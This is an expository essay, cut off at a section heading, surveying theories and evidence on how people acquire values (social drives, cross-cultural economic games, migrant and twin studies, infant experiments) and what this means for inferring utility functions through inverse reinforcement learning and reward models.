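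A drive for admiration could explain almost any sacrifice after the fact, so we need to know when it operates. One reader asked Byrnes why people don't form a group and admire one another all day. Byrnes answered that friends do enjoy each other's admiration, but it is most rewarding from someone who feels important to us. He said that if a friend will think you're wonderful whatever you do, you start to take them for granted and try to impress somebody else. He also thinks that letting someone have their way is a convincing sign that you admire them, and two people can't do that for each other at the same time.

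The same drive can lead people to want different things. Byrnes imagines two eight-year-olds, Joey and Billy, who meet at break. Joey read a book about trains last night, and Billy read one about dinosaurs. Each wants to see the other get excited about a new fact, so each keeps changing the subject. They were both born liking admiration and big, loud, slightly scary things, but the books they happened to read determined what they want to talk about.

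Values that grow out of a drive can also come to motivate people by themselves. Byrnes says that his social drives and the situations he has been in led him to think it is good to act with integrity. He now feels some motivation to do so even when he is certain that nobody will find out. His argument in *Social drives 1* that people can get a reward just by thinking may help to explain this. An honest woman could feel rewarded when she imagines what her friends would think of her honesty, even if they will never know about it.

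### Why people punish others for breaking norms

Byrnes calls the rewards that come from other people's good opinion **Approval Reward**. One reader of his *Social drives 2* agreed that Approval Reward explains why people follow norms, but doubted that it explains why they punish others for breaking them. If nobody had ever seen anyone punish a liar, people wouldn't expect to be admired for doing it.

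Byrnes answered in two steps. In the first, Alice wants pizza, her sister Beth wants sushi, and their parents have to choose one. Beth's arguments for sushi threaten to spoil Alice's evening, so Alice begins to see her as less of a friend and gets angry. Her anger doesn't require a norm, but everyone learns from such scenes that people get angry about things they consider bad. In the second, Carol admires Doris, who loves baggy jeans. If Carol gets angry with Ella for wearing tight ones, Doris will infer that Carol loves baggy jeans too, and Carol finds that thought rewarding.

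This would explain why people enforce norms that protect nobody, such as rules about clothes. Byrnes acknowledges that it is speculative. He assumes that the brain has one group of cells for treating someone as a friend and another for treating them as an enemy, and that each suppresses the other, much as cells for hunger and fullness do, but nobody has found these cells. His theory is also changing quickly. In June 2026 he added a note to an earlier essay, *Valence & Liking / Admiring*, saying that very little of it was still worth reading.

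People might also have a basic motive to follow norms that doesn't depend on approval. Emotion Researcher's *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations* discusses this possibility and describes psychological mechanisms for learning local rules, obeying them and punishing people who don't. If such a motive exists, Carol might object to Ella's jeans without caring what Doris thinks. It would be hard to tell these explanations apart by watching Carol when she is alone, because in Byrnes's account, imagined approval can reward her too.

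### Culture decides what people admire

If Millidge is right that people seek status through whatever their culture admires, the woman from the village may have wanted admiration all her life. She could earn it by feeding strangers in the village, and now earns it with a promotion in the city. Someone who knew only that she wanted admiration could not have predicted either way of earning it.

Evolution may have favored a general wish for status over a fixed wish to excel at one thing, such as hunting. Lecture slides from the University of Utah (2020) describe a study by von Rueden and Jaeggi, who found that high status helped men have more children, by about the same amount whether researchers measured it by strength, hunting skill, wealth or political influence. The slides conclude that whatever a culture values in men is worth striving for. They add that status probably no longer brings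 more children in modern industrial societies, where people may want it only for its own sake.

Byrnes has a rule for separating drives from culture. If people who grew up in similar surroundings differ in how much they want something, he suspects that they differ in an innate drive, because a habit that was simply useful would have spread to all of them. If whole cultures differ, he suspects a learned norm. He thinks people in every culture seek status, some much more than others, and concludes that the drive is innate. In *Social status part 2/2* he suggests that people also have a drive to feel feared, which varies in strength from person to person. The rule is a rough guide, since two children on the same street can have very different parents and friends. Twin studies are a better test.

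Byrnes and Millidge largely agree about where values come from, but they differ over how directly the drive controls behaviour. Millidge thinks people mostly act on learned values, and that the drive influences behaviour through them.

### Values as what attracts us when we imagine it

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, suggests in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (Wentworth, 2025) that you can discover what you value by imagining things and noticing which ones you yearn for. His own list includes a mathematical theory of how minds work, a great night of dancing and the food at certain restaurants.

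He contrasts these values with what he calls Goodness, which is whatever people tell one another they should value. He learned as a child that it is good to share, to follow rules and not to pick his nose. Some of these lessons help people trust one another, but others seem designed to make children easier for adults to manage.

Wentworth thinks we have little control over what attracts us. Many societies have told gay men that they shouldn't be attracted to men. This rarely removes the attraction, but it often makes them ashamed, or makes them hide their feelings and become lonely. Wentworth doesn't conclude that people should ignore Goodness and act on impulse. He describes a man, Albert, who does this and ends up friendless, broke or in prison. Wentworth thinks Albert should keep the many social rules he needs to get what he wants in the long run, and can drop the rest.

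Byrnes objected that this leaves out norms people have made their own. He imagines a 12-year-old girl who likes her pillows arranged a certain way and has never told anyone about it. She rolls her eyes when her parents tell her to be kind. She also loves wearing a crop top with huge sweatpants because the older girls she looks up to do. She got this taste from other people, but she feels it deeply and would be insulted if anyone called it copying.

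Wentworth accepted that the outfit could be one of her values. If imagining it attracts her, she values it, wherever the taste came from. If the thought of being liked attracts her instead, then being liked is the value and the outfit is a means to it.

That answer is reasonable, but it changes what the theory is about. Wentworth uses "values" to mean whatever attracts a person now, and many of those values may not be inborn. Another reader complained that he had defined one category of values by how people experience them and the other by where they come from, which is like dividing computers into laptops and those that run Unix. The categories can overlap, because a person can yearn for something that society taught her to want.

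Another objection is that social feedback keeps retraining these feelings. If the girl's friends start to laugh at crop tops, she may soon stop wanting to wear one. One reader argued that most of what trains our feelings comes from the messages that Wentworth calls Goodness. In that case, if Albert stopped listening to other people, he would change both his behaviour and what he will want next year. So people who follow Wentworth's advice still have to decide whose company to keep, and their present feelings may not be a good guide to that.

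Wentworth agrees that ideas can get into our feelings in this way. When a reader mentioned Communists who yearned for communism so much that they endured torture for it, Wentworth was willing to call communism one of their values. He compared the process to the effect of heroin. He thinks people usually have reason to avoid letting an idea or a drug overwrite their current values, but once that has happened, he sees no particular reason, from their own point of view, to undo it.

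This makes addiction an awkward case for him. One reader compared an addict who yearns for heroin more than anything else, in a society that condemns it, with a gay man in a society that condemns gay sex. Both men may hate themselves for what they yearn for. Yet most of us think the addict is right to wish he didn't want heroin, while the gay man is mistaken if he thinks he would be better off without his attraction. The reader argued that what people want to want must therefore matter, and that we can't learn what that is from either their feelings or society's messages.

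Wentworth's remarks about heroin suggest that the addict differs from the gay man in that the drug overwrote the addict's earlier values. But this difference matters only before the addiction starts. Wentworth's view seems to imply that someone who is already addicted has no special reason to quit, although many addicts desperately want to.

Feelings can also be weak when a value is strong. One reader takes groceries to sick friends and considers this an important value, but finds the thought of going to the shop just annoying. Wentworth could answer that the reader is attracted to the friend's recovery, and that the shopping is a means to it. Another reader said that a new relationship is more exciting to imagine than one that has lasted ten years, even if the old one matters far more. So we can probably learn something about what we value by imagining things, but we should correct for novelty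 and for anything we take for granted.

### Concepts charged with feeling

Sotala suggested in 2016 how such feelings might become attached to things. An animal can't observe how many descendants its choices will leave, so evolution gave it rewards for things that tended to help it leave more, such as food, play and exploration. Its brain then has to learn which situations lead to rewards. On Sotala's account, people group those situations under concepts, and the concepts become associated with good or bad feelings. People then value the things these concepts stand for, even for their own sake.

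The feeling attached to one concept can spread to another. Someone afraid of snakes may refuse to go to the zoo, and later become anxious about any friend who might suggest a trip there. The feeling can also change with the state of the body. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but they want it when they are short of salt, even if they have never tasted it in that state.

Sotala also cites evidence that the brain handles wanting and liking separately. Researchers can suppress an animal's wanting without affecting its liking, or its liking without affecting its wanting. Sotala tentatively treats liking as the better guide to what matters to us, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. This could distinguish Wentworth's addict, if he craves a drug he no longer enjoys, from the gay man, who both wants and likes his partner. But it doesn't distinguish them if the addict still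 loves heroin.

Knowing the concept behind a preference also helps us apply it to new cases. American law used to give landowners control of everything above their land. Under that rule, each aeroplane flight would have trespassed on thousands of properties, so Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Someone who knew why people wanted to control their land could see that high-flying planes did owners little harm, which a list of preferences that included "landowners control the sky" would not have shown.

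Sotala finds no theoretical reason to expect a person's values to produce consistent rankings. Abortion may feel wrong to someone when she thinks about the fetus and right when she thinks about the woman. She may go back and forth until one side feels stronger, and the opposing feelings may then be weaker in her next dilemma. If she had considered the dilemmas in the opposite order, she might have reached different conclusions about both. Sotala admits that the proposal isn't yet specific enough to make new predictions, so for now it mainly connects what psychologists and computer scientists already know.

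### Moral intuitions that nearly everyone shares

In December 2025 Roger Dearnaley proposed that an AI should look for the part of human values that evolution gave everyone. In *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* he defines human values as evolutionary adaptations for preferring some outcomes over others. Some of these serve a person and her relatives. Others, such as a sense of fairness, are compromises that let people live together, and he thinks these are especially important for AI.

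He says our shared moral intuitions are weaker than a utility function. They give only an approximate **partial ordering**, ranking some pairs of outcomes and leaving others unranked.

Suppose a village has to decide what to do with its harvest. The villagers can share it equally, each family can keep what it grew, or one family can seize everything and let the rest starve. Nearly everyone would rank the seizure last. But people disagree about which of the other two options is fairer, so suppose that our common intuitions don't rank them.

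A utility function that scores sharing 10, keeping 6 and seizing 0 respects this partial ordering, and so does one that scores them 6, 10 and 0, but one that scores seizing highest doesn't. Two of the six ways to rank the three options without ties put seizing last. An AI that used either of those rankings would not let the villagers starve, but it would also be ranking sharing against keeping, which evolution had left open. Dearnaley accepts this because different societies can settle such questions to suit their circumstances.

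He also acknowledges that evolutionary psychology is immature and that many of its explanations are plausible but untested stories. He uses the field to define what the AI should study, and most of that study has yet to be done.

Some readers doubted that the definition identifies the right values. One pointed out that people evolved to favour their own tribe, and that concern for all of humanity is a late and unusual development. Dearnaley argues that fairness applies to every member of a society, and that trade has made the whole world one society. Yet somebody had to persuade people to see it that way, and many still don't. The same reader said that ambition and the wish to dominate are also part of human nature, and would be dangerous to copy into an AI. Dearnaley replies that the AI should serve human values without sharing our wish to preserve ourselves.

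Dearnaley doesn't always side with people's intuitions. He expects people to feel that intelligent machines deserve moral concern, and calls this a mistake because such feelings evolved for dealing with other evolved creatures. For our love of sugar and fat, which now makes us ill, he wants the AI to discuss with us what we would want if we knew more and had evolved further. So he sometimes appeals to what we evolved to want and sometimes to what would be good for us now, and an AI would need to know which to follow when they conflict. Philosophers raise a related worry when they challenge our values by pointing to their evolutionary origins. An intuition may have spread because it helped our ancestors have children, which is a poor reason to think it is correct. Dale and Saad examine how such arguments bear on aligning AI.

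### Why fixed drives need not add up to one utility function

Drives work by training a person, so what she comes to value depends on the training as well as the drives. Even drives that never change do not by themselves give her a fixed utility function.

Imagine twin sisters who are born with exactly the same drives. Each begins by valuing hospitality at 0. Whenever one of them hosts a stranger, its value to her moves halfway towards the praise she receives:

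new value = old value + ½ × (praise − old value)

Praise for hosting is always 8 in the village and 0 in the city. The first sister hosts three strangers in the village, and the value she places on hosting rises to 4, 6 and then 7. She moves to the city and hosts three more, and it falls to 3.5, 1.75 and about 0.9. The second sister hosts her first three strangers in the city, where her value stays at 0, and her next three in the village, where it rises to 7. If both sisters value a quiet evening at 3, the first now prefers to stay at home and the second prefers to have a guest. They have the same drives and had the same six experiences in a different order.

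Someone who believes in a hidden utility function could say that both sisters want praise, and that these numbers are their guesses about how to get it. We could test this by telling the second sister that nobody will ever hear about her next guest. If she loses interest, hospitality was only a means to praise. If she still wants to host him, as Byrnes still wants to act with integrity when nobody will find out, she and her sister have different ends. Her new end may not last, because after a few guests without praise she would hardly value hospitality at all. An AI that helps her would have to decide whether to serve what she wants now or what her drives will probably lead her to want later.

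We could instead take her utility function to be the total reward she receives over her life, a single number whose sources her drives fix. But this reward is a measure of signals in her brain, so she could maximize it by stimulating them directly. Byrnes says a future without friendship or compassion seems bad to him and to almost everybody, and he doubts that reflection would change his mind. One reader replied that people might well choose direct stimulation after enough reflection. Wentworth says we value the things in the world that cause our feelings, not the feelings themselves. If he is right, a person's utility function has to be about the world, and her drives alone don't determine it.

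Drives can also reward a thought and punish the action that should follow it. Byrnes borrows an example from the writer Scott Alexander, about someone who likes the idea of studying Swahili but dislikes doing it, so she keeps intending to study and never does. Byrnes thinks our everyday wants come from hundreds of sources, such as hunger and laziness, whereas our wishes about what sort of person to be come mostly from the drive for status. That would explain why those wishes seem more coherent than our other wants. It would also mean that an AI that prioritized them for their coherence would mostly be serving our wish to be admired.

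## How much of what people value comes from those around them

The twin sisters who learned to want different things were imaginary. Researchers can't raise a real person twice, so to find out how much the people around us shape our values, they compare societies, follow migrants, and study twins, children and babies.

### Dividing money in 15 societies

In the ultimatum game, an experimenter gives one player some money to divide with a stranger. If the stranger accepts the offer, both keep their shares, and if not, neither gets anything. University students offer 40% to 45% of the money on average, and they reject offers of 20% about half the time. Someone who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a player who expected this should offer as little as possible.

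Students everywhere lead fairly similar lives, so their behaviour tells us little about people in general. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues (2005), in *"Economic man" in cross-cultural perspective*, describe games that field researchers ran with 564 pairs of people in 15 small-scale societies of foragers, herders and small farmers. Each pair played once, anonymously, for at least a day's wages. Average offers ranged from about a quarter of the money to nearly three-fifths. These are some of the results:

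| Society | Country | Average offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quichua | Ecuador | 25% | 0 of 14 |
| Machiguenga | Peru | 26% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza | Tanzania | 33% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane | Bolivia | 37% | 0 of 70 |
| Au | Papua New Guinea | 43% | 8 of 30 |
| Achuar | Ecuador | 43% | 2 of 15 |
| Aché | Paraguay | 48% | 0 of 51 |
| Lamalera | Indonesia | 57% | 4 of 20 (offers made up by the researcher) |

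Two features of a society predicted its average offer. One was how much people's livelihoods depended on cooperating with others outside their close family. Machiguenga families mostly support themselves, while the people of Lamalera hunt whales in large crews. The other combined how much people used markets, how big their settlements were and how complex their politics was. Together these accounted for 47% of the variation in average offers. In an earlier report, *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001), Henrich, Boyd and colleagues had put the figure at 68%, using a simpler measure of markets, so the exact number isn't very reliable. The researchers also ranked the societies subjectively, by standing in a line, comparing the society each had studied with their neighbours', and swapping places until nobody needed to move.

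The 47% is a share of the differences between societies, and a player's group accounted for only about 12% of the variation in individual offers. The two features therefore account for about 6% (0.47 × 0.12) of the variation between players. Little of the rest could be explained, since sex, age, wealth and schooling didn't consistently predict offers.

Henrich and colleagues suspect that players compared the game to familiar situations. Aché hunters leave their catch at the edge of camp for others to find and share out, and nearly all offered 40% or more. Hadza hunters also share meat, but some wait until dark to sneak it home, and they made low offers and often rejected the low offers they received. The Au sometimes rejected offers of more than half. In their villages, accepting a large gift puts you in the giver's debt, and he may demand repayment at an awkward time.

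These results fit the view that people learn values from one another, but they also fit the other accounts. An Au man who turns down 60% may want the same things as an American student, but have learned that accepting a generous offer creates obligations. Someone who believes in fixed drives can say that people everywhere want to be admired, and that sharing a whale fairly earns admiration in Lamalera. Someone who believes in the meaning goal can say the same about meaning. The results do rule out the idea that people everywhere maximise their own winnings and expect others to do the same, which failed in all 15 societies.

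### Neighbours who play differently

A better comparison comes from one place in Ecuador where Achuar and Quichua people live together and often intermarry. The researcher paired them at random, so players from both groups faced the same chance of having an offer rejected. The Achuar still offered 43% on average and the Quichua 25%. Different incentives can't explain that gap. The two groups may have wanted different things or had different beliefs about what a partner would accept. Only 29 people made offers, so one or two unusual players could also have moved the averages noticeably.

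Fear of rejection probably affects offers in the ultimatum game. In several societies, people offered slightly more than the highest amount that a partner might plausibly refuse. Researchers in three societies removed that fear by also running a dictator game, in which the other player must accept whatever he is given. Average gifts were 31% of the stake among the Orma of Kenya, 20% among the Hadza and 32% among the Tsimane. These gifts were between 60% and 86% of what each group offered in the ultimatum game, so fear of rejection could explain some of the generosity but not most of it.

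Living among different people doesn't always change how much people share. Torguud Mongols and Kazakhs have separate histories and cultures, yet they offered 35% and 36%. Each group had only ten pairs, however, and Henrich and colleagues say they can't tell whether a society's economy shapes how people share or the other way round.

### People who move, and their children

By studying migrants, researchers can separate the influence of where people live now from that of where they learned their values. In *Culture, Context, and the Taste for Redistribution* (2011), Luttmer and Singhal looked at survey answers from immigrants across Europe on whether governments should reduce income differences. Immigrants from countries where most people favour redistribution tended to favour it more than other immigrants of similar means. Immigrants' opinions were about as strongly linked to the average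 opinion in their birth country as to their household income. The link with birth-country opinion was weaker among more assimilated immigrants, but still strong among immigrants' children.

Two immigrants in the same city pay the same taxes and can claim similar benefits, so their present circumstances don't easily explain why they disagree. Their upbringing might explain it, although it could have given them different beliefs about why people are poor as well as different values.

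The differences shrink over more generations, some much faster than others. *Culture: Persistence and Evolution* (Giavazzi, Petkov and Schiantarelli, 2019) studied Americans descended from European immigrants. Their attitudes to cooperation, effort and children's independence moved towards the American average fairly quickly, while deep religious beliefs, political orientation and some family values moved very slowly. Evolution could not have changed people's drives in a few generations, so this is good evidence that people learn a lot of what they value. But the study compares different people in each generation, and marriage outside the group would also make descendants more alike.

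Few studies have measured the same migrants' values before and after they moved. *Personal Values Before and After Migration* (Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo, 2011) did so with people of Finnish descent who left Russia for Finland. After the move, the migrants put more weight on security and on concern for all people, and less on power and achievement. In a later follow-up, some of these changes had reversed, which looks more like a response to the upheaval of moving than a steady absorption of Finnish values. The group was small, and the study had no matching group of people who had planned to move but stayed.

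Theodore Newcomb's *Personality and Social Change* (1943) is the best-known study of how people's views change when they join a new social group within the same country. Newcomb taught at Bennington, a women's college in Vermont where most students came from well-off Republican families and most of the staff were liberals. Before the presidential election of 1936, 62% of first-year students supported the Republican candidate, compared with 43% of second-years and 15% of those in their last two years. Newcomb also followed students through college and found that those who stayed closest to their families were the ones whose views changed least.

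These students had chosen Bennington, and they learned facts there as well as opinions. A young woman who had never met anyone out of work might change her vote after reading about the Depression, without changing her values. The study shows that a few years in new surroundings can accompany a large change in political loyalty, but it can't separate the influence of friends from that of books.

### Children who copy useless steps

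Children copy other people readily, even when the actions plainly don't work. In *Causal Knowledge and Imitation/Emulation Switching* (2005), Horner and Whiten showed young chimpanzees and children aged three and four how to get a reward out of a box. The demonstration included poking a stick into a hole in the top, which did nothing. When the box was opaque, both species copied the poking. When it was transparent and they could see that the poking was pointless, the chimpanzees mostly skipped it, but the children mostly still copied it.

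Children often copy even the unnecessary steps in what an adult shows them, which psychologists call **overimitation**. Lyons, Young and Keil found in *The Hidden Structure of Overimitation* (2007) that children kept doing this even after an experimenter had told them to skip any unnecessary steps. The habit can be useful because a child often can't tell which steps matter, and finding out for herself which mushrooms are poisonous could kill her. The philosophical paper *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* makes a similar argument about approval and disapproval, since a child who meets disapproval when she reaches for a poisonous mushroom can learn to avoid it without eating it.

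Readiness to copy seems to depend partly on upbringing. In *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation* (2015), Berl and Hewlett gave a similar task to children in the Congo Basin. Among children who got the reward, 60% of the Aka, who are hunter-gatherers, reached it without copying the useless steps, compared with 15% of the neighbouring Ngandu, who farm, and none of the Western children of similar age. Aka adults copied more than Aka children did.

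These experiments show that children learn methods from other people without needing a reason for each step. The children may also be learning a norm, if they think that poking the box is how it is done, but the experiments don't show that they come to care about poking boxes. The children who came to want plastic discs after seeing others receive them are better evidence about values, because what they would work for changed.

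### What twin studies measure

Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that differ between people. If both kinds grow up in equally similar surroundings, then any extra similarity between identical twins should be due to genes. Call the correlation between twins' scores r, which is 1 if twins always match and 0 if they are no more alike than strangers. The standard estimates are

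heritability = 2 × (r for identical twins − r for fraternal twins)

shared environment = 2 × (r for fraternal twins) − (r for identical twins)

For example, if identical twins correlate at 0.6 and fraternal twins at 0.4, heritability is 0.4 and the shared environment accounts for 0.2. The remaining 0.4 covers everything that makes identical twins differ, including having different friends and measurement error.

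Alford, Funk and Hibbing (2005) used this method in *Are Political Orientations Genetically Transmitted?*, with survey answers from thousands of adult American twins. They estimated the heritability of overall conservatism at 43% and the effect of the shared environment at 22%. For which party people identified with, heritability was only 14% and the shared environment 41%. So home seems to have influenced the twins' choice of party more than genes did, while genes mattered more for their general outlook. In *Work Values*, a study that included twins who had grown up apart, Keller, Bouchard and colleagues (1992) attributed about 40% of the variation in what people want from a job, such as security or status, to genes.

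These results count against the view that parents simply hand their values down. If they did, fraternal twins from the same home would be nearly as alike as identical ones. But parents and friends may treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins, and the formula would then count some of other people's influence as genetic. Studies of twins raised apart largely avoid this problem, but researchers can find only a few dozen pairs, and adoption agencies may have placed the twins in similar homes.

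Hatemi, Funk and colleagues (2009), in *Genetic and Environmental Transmission of Political Attitudes over a Life Time*, found no sign of genetic influence on political attitudes in childhood or adolescence. Genetic influence appeared in people's early twenties, among those who had left their parents' home. Perhaps inherited temperament begins to affect people's attitudes once their parents have less say. Temperament may also affect values indirectly, for example if an outgoing woman seeks out adventurous friends and then picks up their values.

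Heritability measures how much of the variation in a trait within a particular population comes from genetic differences. A heritability of 43% for conservatism therefore doesn't mean that 43% of your conservatism comes from your genes and the rest from other people. Suppose people learn from those around them how much to value feeding strangers, and villagers learn to value it at 8 and city dwellers at 2. An inborn difference in warmth then raises half the people in each place by one point and lowers the other half by one. Genes account for all the variation within each place, so heritability is 100% in both, even though the villagers learned nearly all of their hospitality from one another.

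Now suppose a researcher studies equal numbers of people from both places. The difference between places contributes a variance of 3² = 9, and inborn warmth contributes 1² = 1. Heritability falls to 1 ÷ 10, or 10%, although nobody's genes or values have changed. Twin researchers usually work within one country, so their figures don't include what its people all learned from one another. Heritability can therefore be high within a society even when learned differences between societies are large. The "shared environment" includes only what twins share, which is mostly their home. The influence of a friend or husband whom only one twin has is counted in the remainder, so a low figure for the shared environment doesn't show that other people have little effect.

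### Moral rules that most societies share

Oliver Scott Curry's theory of morality as cooperation predicts that people everywhere will approve of seven kinds of behaviour, because each solves a problem of living together: helping family, being loyal to one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing disputed goods fairly and respecting property. If values came only from other people, with nothing inborn to guide them, we might instead expect to find societies that admire cowardice or despise parents who look after their children.

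*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) summarises an earlier test by Curry and colleagues. Coders read 3,460 paragraphs that ethnographers had written about the morals of 60 societies, and found 962 judgements on the seven kinds of behaviour. All but one were favourable, and the exception came from a society that admired open theft because it showed dominance. Respect for property appeared in 90% of the societies and helping family in 78%, but fairness appeared in only 15%, partly because the coders counted it only where people divided something they might otherwise have fought over.

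To avoid reading so much by hand, Alfano and colleagues built a dictionary of words connected with each of the seven values and had a computer count them in writing on 256 societies, including the original 60. They again found most of the values in most societies, with minor differences between regions and ways of making a living. Counting words is a crude way to detect a value. They had to leave out "own", for example, because it appears in "her own family" as well as in talk about property. The counts also depend on which customs an outsider thought worth writing down. The cross-cultural study *Gods are watching and so what?* warns that such databases have systematic gaps and unrepresentative samples.

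Researchers who look for seven values that help people cooperate may also miss values that don't. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment*, a review of research on morality, criticises the theory for neglecting disgust and ideas of purity. Rules about food, sex and the dead may differ far more from one society to another than rules about theft.

The surveys still make it hard to believe that culture can teach people to value anything at all, but we can't tell from them whether the shared values are inborn. Every society has children to look after and belongings to quarrel over, so each could have worked out similar rules and taught them to its young. Alfano and colleagues say their theory would fit inborn feelings, inherited customs or deliberately designed institutions equally well.

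Societies that share a list of values can also disagree about what to do when those values conflict. Two societies may both praise loyalty to family and respect for property, but disagree about whether a woman should report her brother for theft. An AI that learned only the list would not be able to tell what to do in such cases.

### Babies and helpers

Young babies have had little time to learn from anyone, so a moral preference at that age would be strong evidence that such preferences are partly inborn. In an experiment by Hamlin and Wynn, babies watched a puppet struggle to open a box with a toy inside. A second puppet helped and a third got in the way. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, report that 75% of the nine-month-olds in that experiment reached for the helper. They tried twice to repeat the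 result, and other researchers now count their study among the failed replications.

*Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* (Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone, 2020) reports a related experiment, run with detailed advice from Hamlin, in which only 16 of 32 babies chose the helper. If three-quarters of babies prefer helpers, a group of 32 would produce a result that low only about once in 500 attempts. The largest test, *Infants' Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers* (Lucca and colleagues, 2025), combined results on 567 babies from 37 laboratories, and 49% chose the helper.

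The preference for helpers may still exist in a weaker form. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* measured where babies looked instead of what they reached for, and found that they looked more at helpers. Looking may be the more sensitive measure, and the ball scene used in the study may produce a larger effect than the boxes and hills in most of the failed replications. Results were mixed when the same character sometimes helped and sometimes didn't. *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds* reviews ten years of joint studies by a network of laboratories. It concludes that some findings about infants replicate well and others don't, and that larger samples alone won't fix the methods.

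I think these experiments are weak evidence either way. A baby can look at a helper without valuing help, and an 11-month-old has already spent nearly a year with people who feed and comfort her. But even if newborns had no moral preferences, that wouldn't show that people learn them from others, because some inborn drives, such as sexual desire, appear only years later. Henrich and colleagues mention experiments in which people share more fairly as they get older, up to about age 22, which either learning or maturation could explain.

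### Changing only the company

To tell the accounts apart, we would need to change the company people keep while keeping everything else the same. Suppose we could randomly assign volunteers to live for a few years with people who prize hospitality or with people who prize ambition. Both groups would hear the same facts about travellers and careers, then make real choices in private with the same money at stake, such as whether to give up a paid evening to host a stranger. Later, half of each group would swap homes and choose again.

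If each person has a stable utility function that doesn't depend on who they are with, the two groups should make the same private choices, because they have the same information and incentives. If people learn values from others, the groups should drift apart, and those who swap should drift back. If people have a stable goal of finding meaning, the choices can differ, but only where the volunteers also differ in how meaningful they rate hosting on a separate questionnaire. If a drive to be admired causes the changes, people should adopt the values of housemates they look up to and ignore those of housemates they don't, even when they hear both equally often.

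Nobody could run this experiment perfectly. Other people's approval is an incentive, and making choices private would remove only part of it because, according to Steven Byrnes, people can feel rewarded by approval they only imagine. People also learn from those around them, so someone who lives with a happy host learns that hosting can be enjoyable. An experimenter could ask volunteers what they expect from hosting and compare those who expect the same things, but this wouldn't settle every case.

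In *Does Integration Change Gender Attitudes?*, Dahl, Kotsadam and Rooth (2021) studied recruits whom the Norwegian army had randomly assigned to all-male or mixed-gender teams that lived and worked together for eight weeks. Men in mixed teams were 14 percentage points more likely than men in all-male teams to think that mixed teams perform at least as well as single-sex ones. That is mostly a belief, and they had just seen the evidence for it. But they were also 8 percentage points more likely to say that couples should share housework equally, which is closer to a value and has little to do with military performance.

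Six months later, when the men no longer lived with women, their answers matched those of the men from all-male teams. If they had only learned facts about women, the effect would probably have lasted longer. They may have adopted a value from the people around them and lost it when they lived with different people. They may also have told the researchers what their teammates would have liked to hear, which private choices with something at stake would have tested better. Eight weeks is also very short compared with the years that migrants spend in a new country. An AI assistant that asked these men about housework in the eighth week would have recorded a view that some of them no longer expressed six months later.

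## Whether an AI can infer a utility function from what people do

Most researchers who try to align AI with human values rely on evidence much like the recruits' answers about housework. Smart and colleagues reviewed 94 papers by such researchers, who mostly leave values undefined and record preferences instead, usually by asking a rater which of a language model's two answers to a question is better. In 90% of the papers the researchers treat values as measurable, and in 91% they don't say which group of people the values belong to. Reviewers who read the same paper agreed on each of these points at least 80% of the time, so both figures are fairly reliable. Only 29 papers give the number of human raters, usually fewer than 100, though some of the others used AI raters instead.

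If each person has a coherent utility function, researchers don't have to define human values. Each choice a person makes is evidence about their function, and an AI that observes enough choices might be able to infer the rest of it.

### Working backwards from behaviour

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. In chess the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Nobody has a rule like that for cleaning a table or scrambling an egg.

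**Inverse reinforcement learning** infers a reward function from an agent's behaviour, assuming that the agent is pursuing that reward. According to *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the method in 2000, and economists had separately developed very similar mathematics to study how people make decisions over time.

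Suppose a cyclist can take a hilly road in 20 minutes or a flat one in 25. If she takes the flat road, avoiding the hill is worth at least 5 minutes to her. If she switches to the hilly road when roadworks slow the flat one to 32 minutes, avoiding the hill is worth at most 12. An AI that has seen many such choices can estimate how much extra time she will spend to avoid hills, and then suggest a route in a city where she has never cycled, which it couldn't do if it had only copied her turns.

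Rawat and Rust know of no larger published use of the method than the one in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and the quality of its suggested routes improved by 16% to 24%. Route planning suits the method well because the traveller has already said where she wants to go, so the function has to capture only which roads she prefers, not why she is making the trip.

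### Choices that vary

People often choose differently when the options look the same. The usual way to allow for this is to assume that a person picks option a with probability

P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a))

where R(a) is the reward she gets from it and β measures how consistently she picks the better option. If β is 0, she chooses at random. For two options A and B, the formula gives the odds

P(A) / P(B) = exp(β × (R(A) − R(B)))

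If A is worth 2 and B is worth 1, someone with β = 1 picks A about 73% of the time, and someone with β = 3 picks it about 95% of the time.

Rawat and Rust point out that the same formula has two interpretations. Machine-learning researchers usually assume that a person's choices are partly random, while economists assume that she always picks what is best for her but that the observer can't see some of her reasons. For example, a woman who usually eats cake may choose salad on days when she had cake for breakfast, which the observer doesn't know about. An assistant that always orders her cake would be correcting mistakes under the first interpretation, but ignoring her reasons under the second.

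Developers use the formula to train language models on comparisons. In this form it is called the Bradley–Terry model. They train a separate network, the reward model, to score answers so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

fits the raters' choices as closely as possible, and then train the language model to write answers that score highly. As *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) explains, this approach assumes that people have a hidden reward function that produces their stated preferences, or at least that it is reasonable to model them as if they did.

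Developers can test the assumption. If raters prefer A to B 80% of the time, the odds are 4 to 1. If they also prefer B to C 80% of the time, the odds for A over C should be 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or about 94%. But if they instead prefer C to A 80% of the time, the best-fitting model gives all three answers the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. Training still finishes normally, and the scores don't show that the raters had strong opinions about each pair. So being able to train a reward model is no evidence that the raters have a utility function.

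Pooling people's choices can also produce a cycle even when each person is consistent. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C from best to worst, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

### Assistants that are unsure what people want

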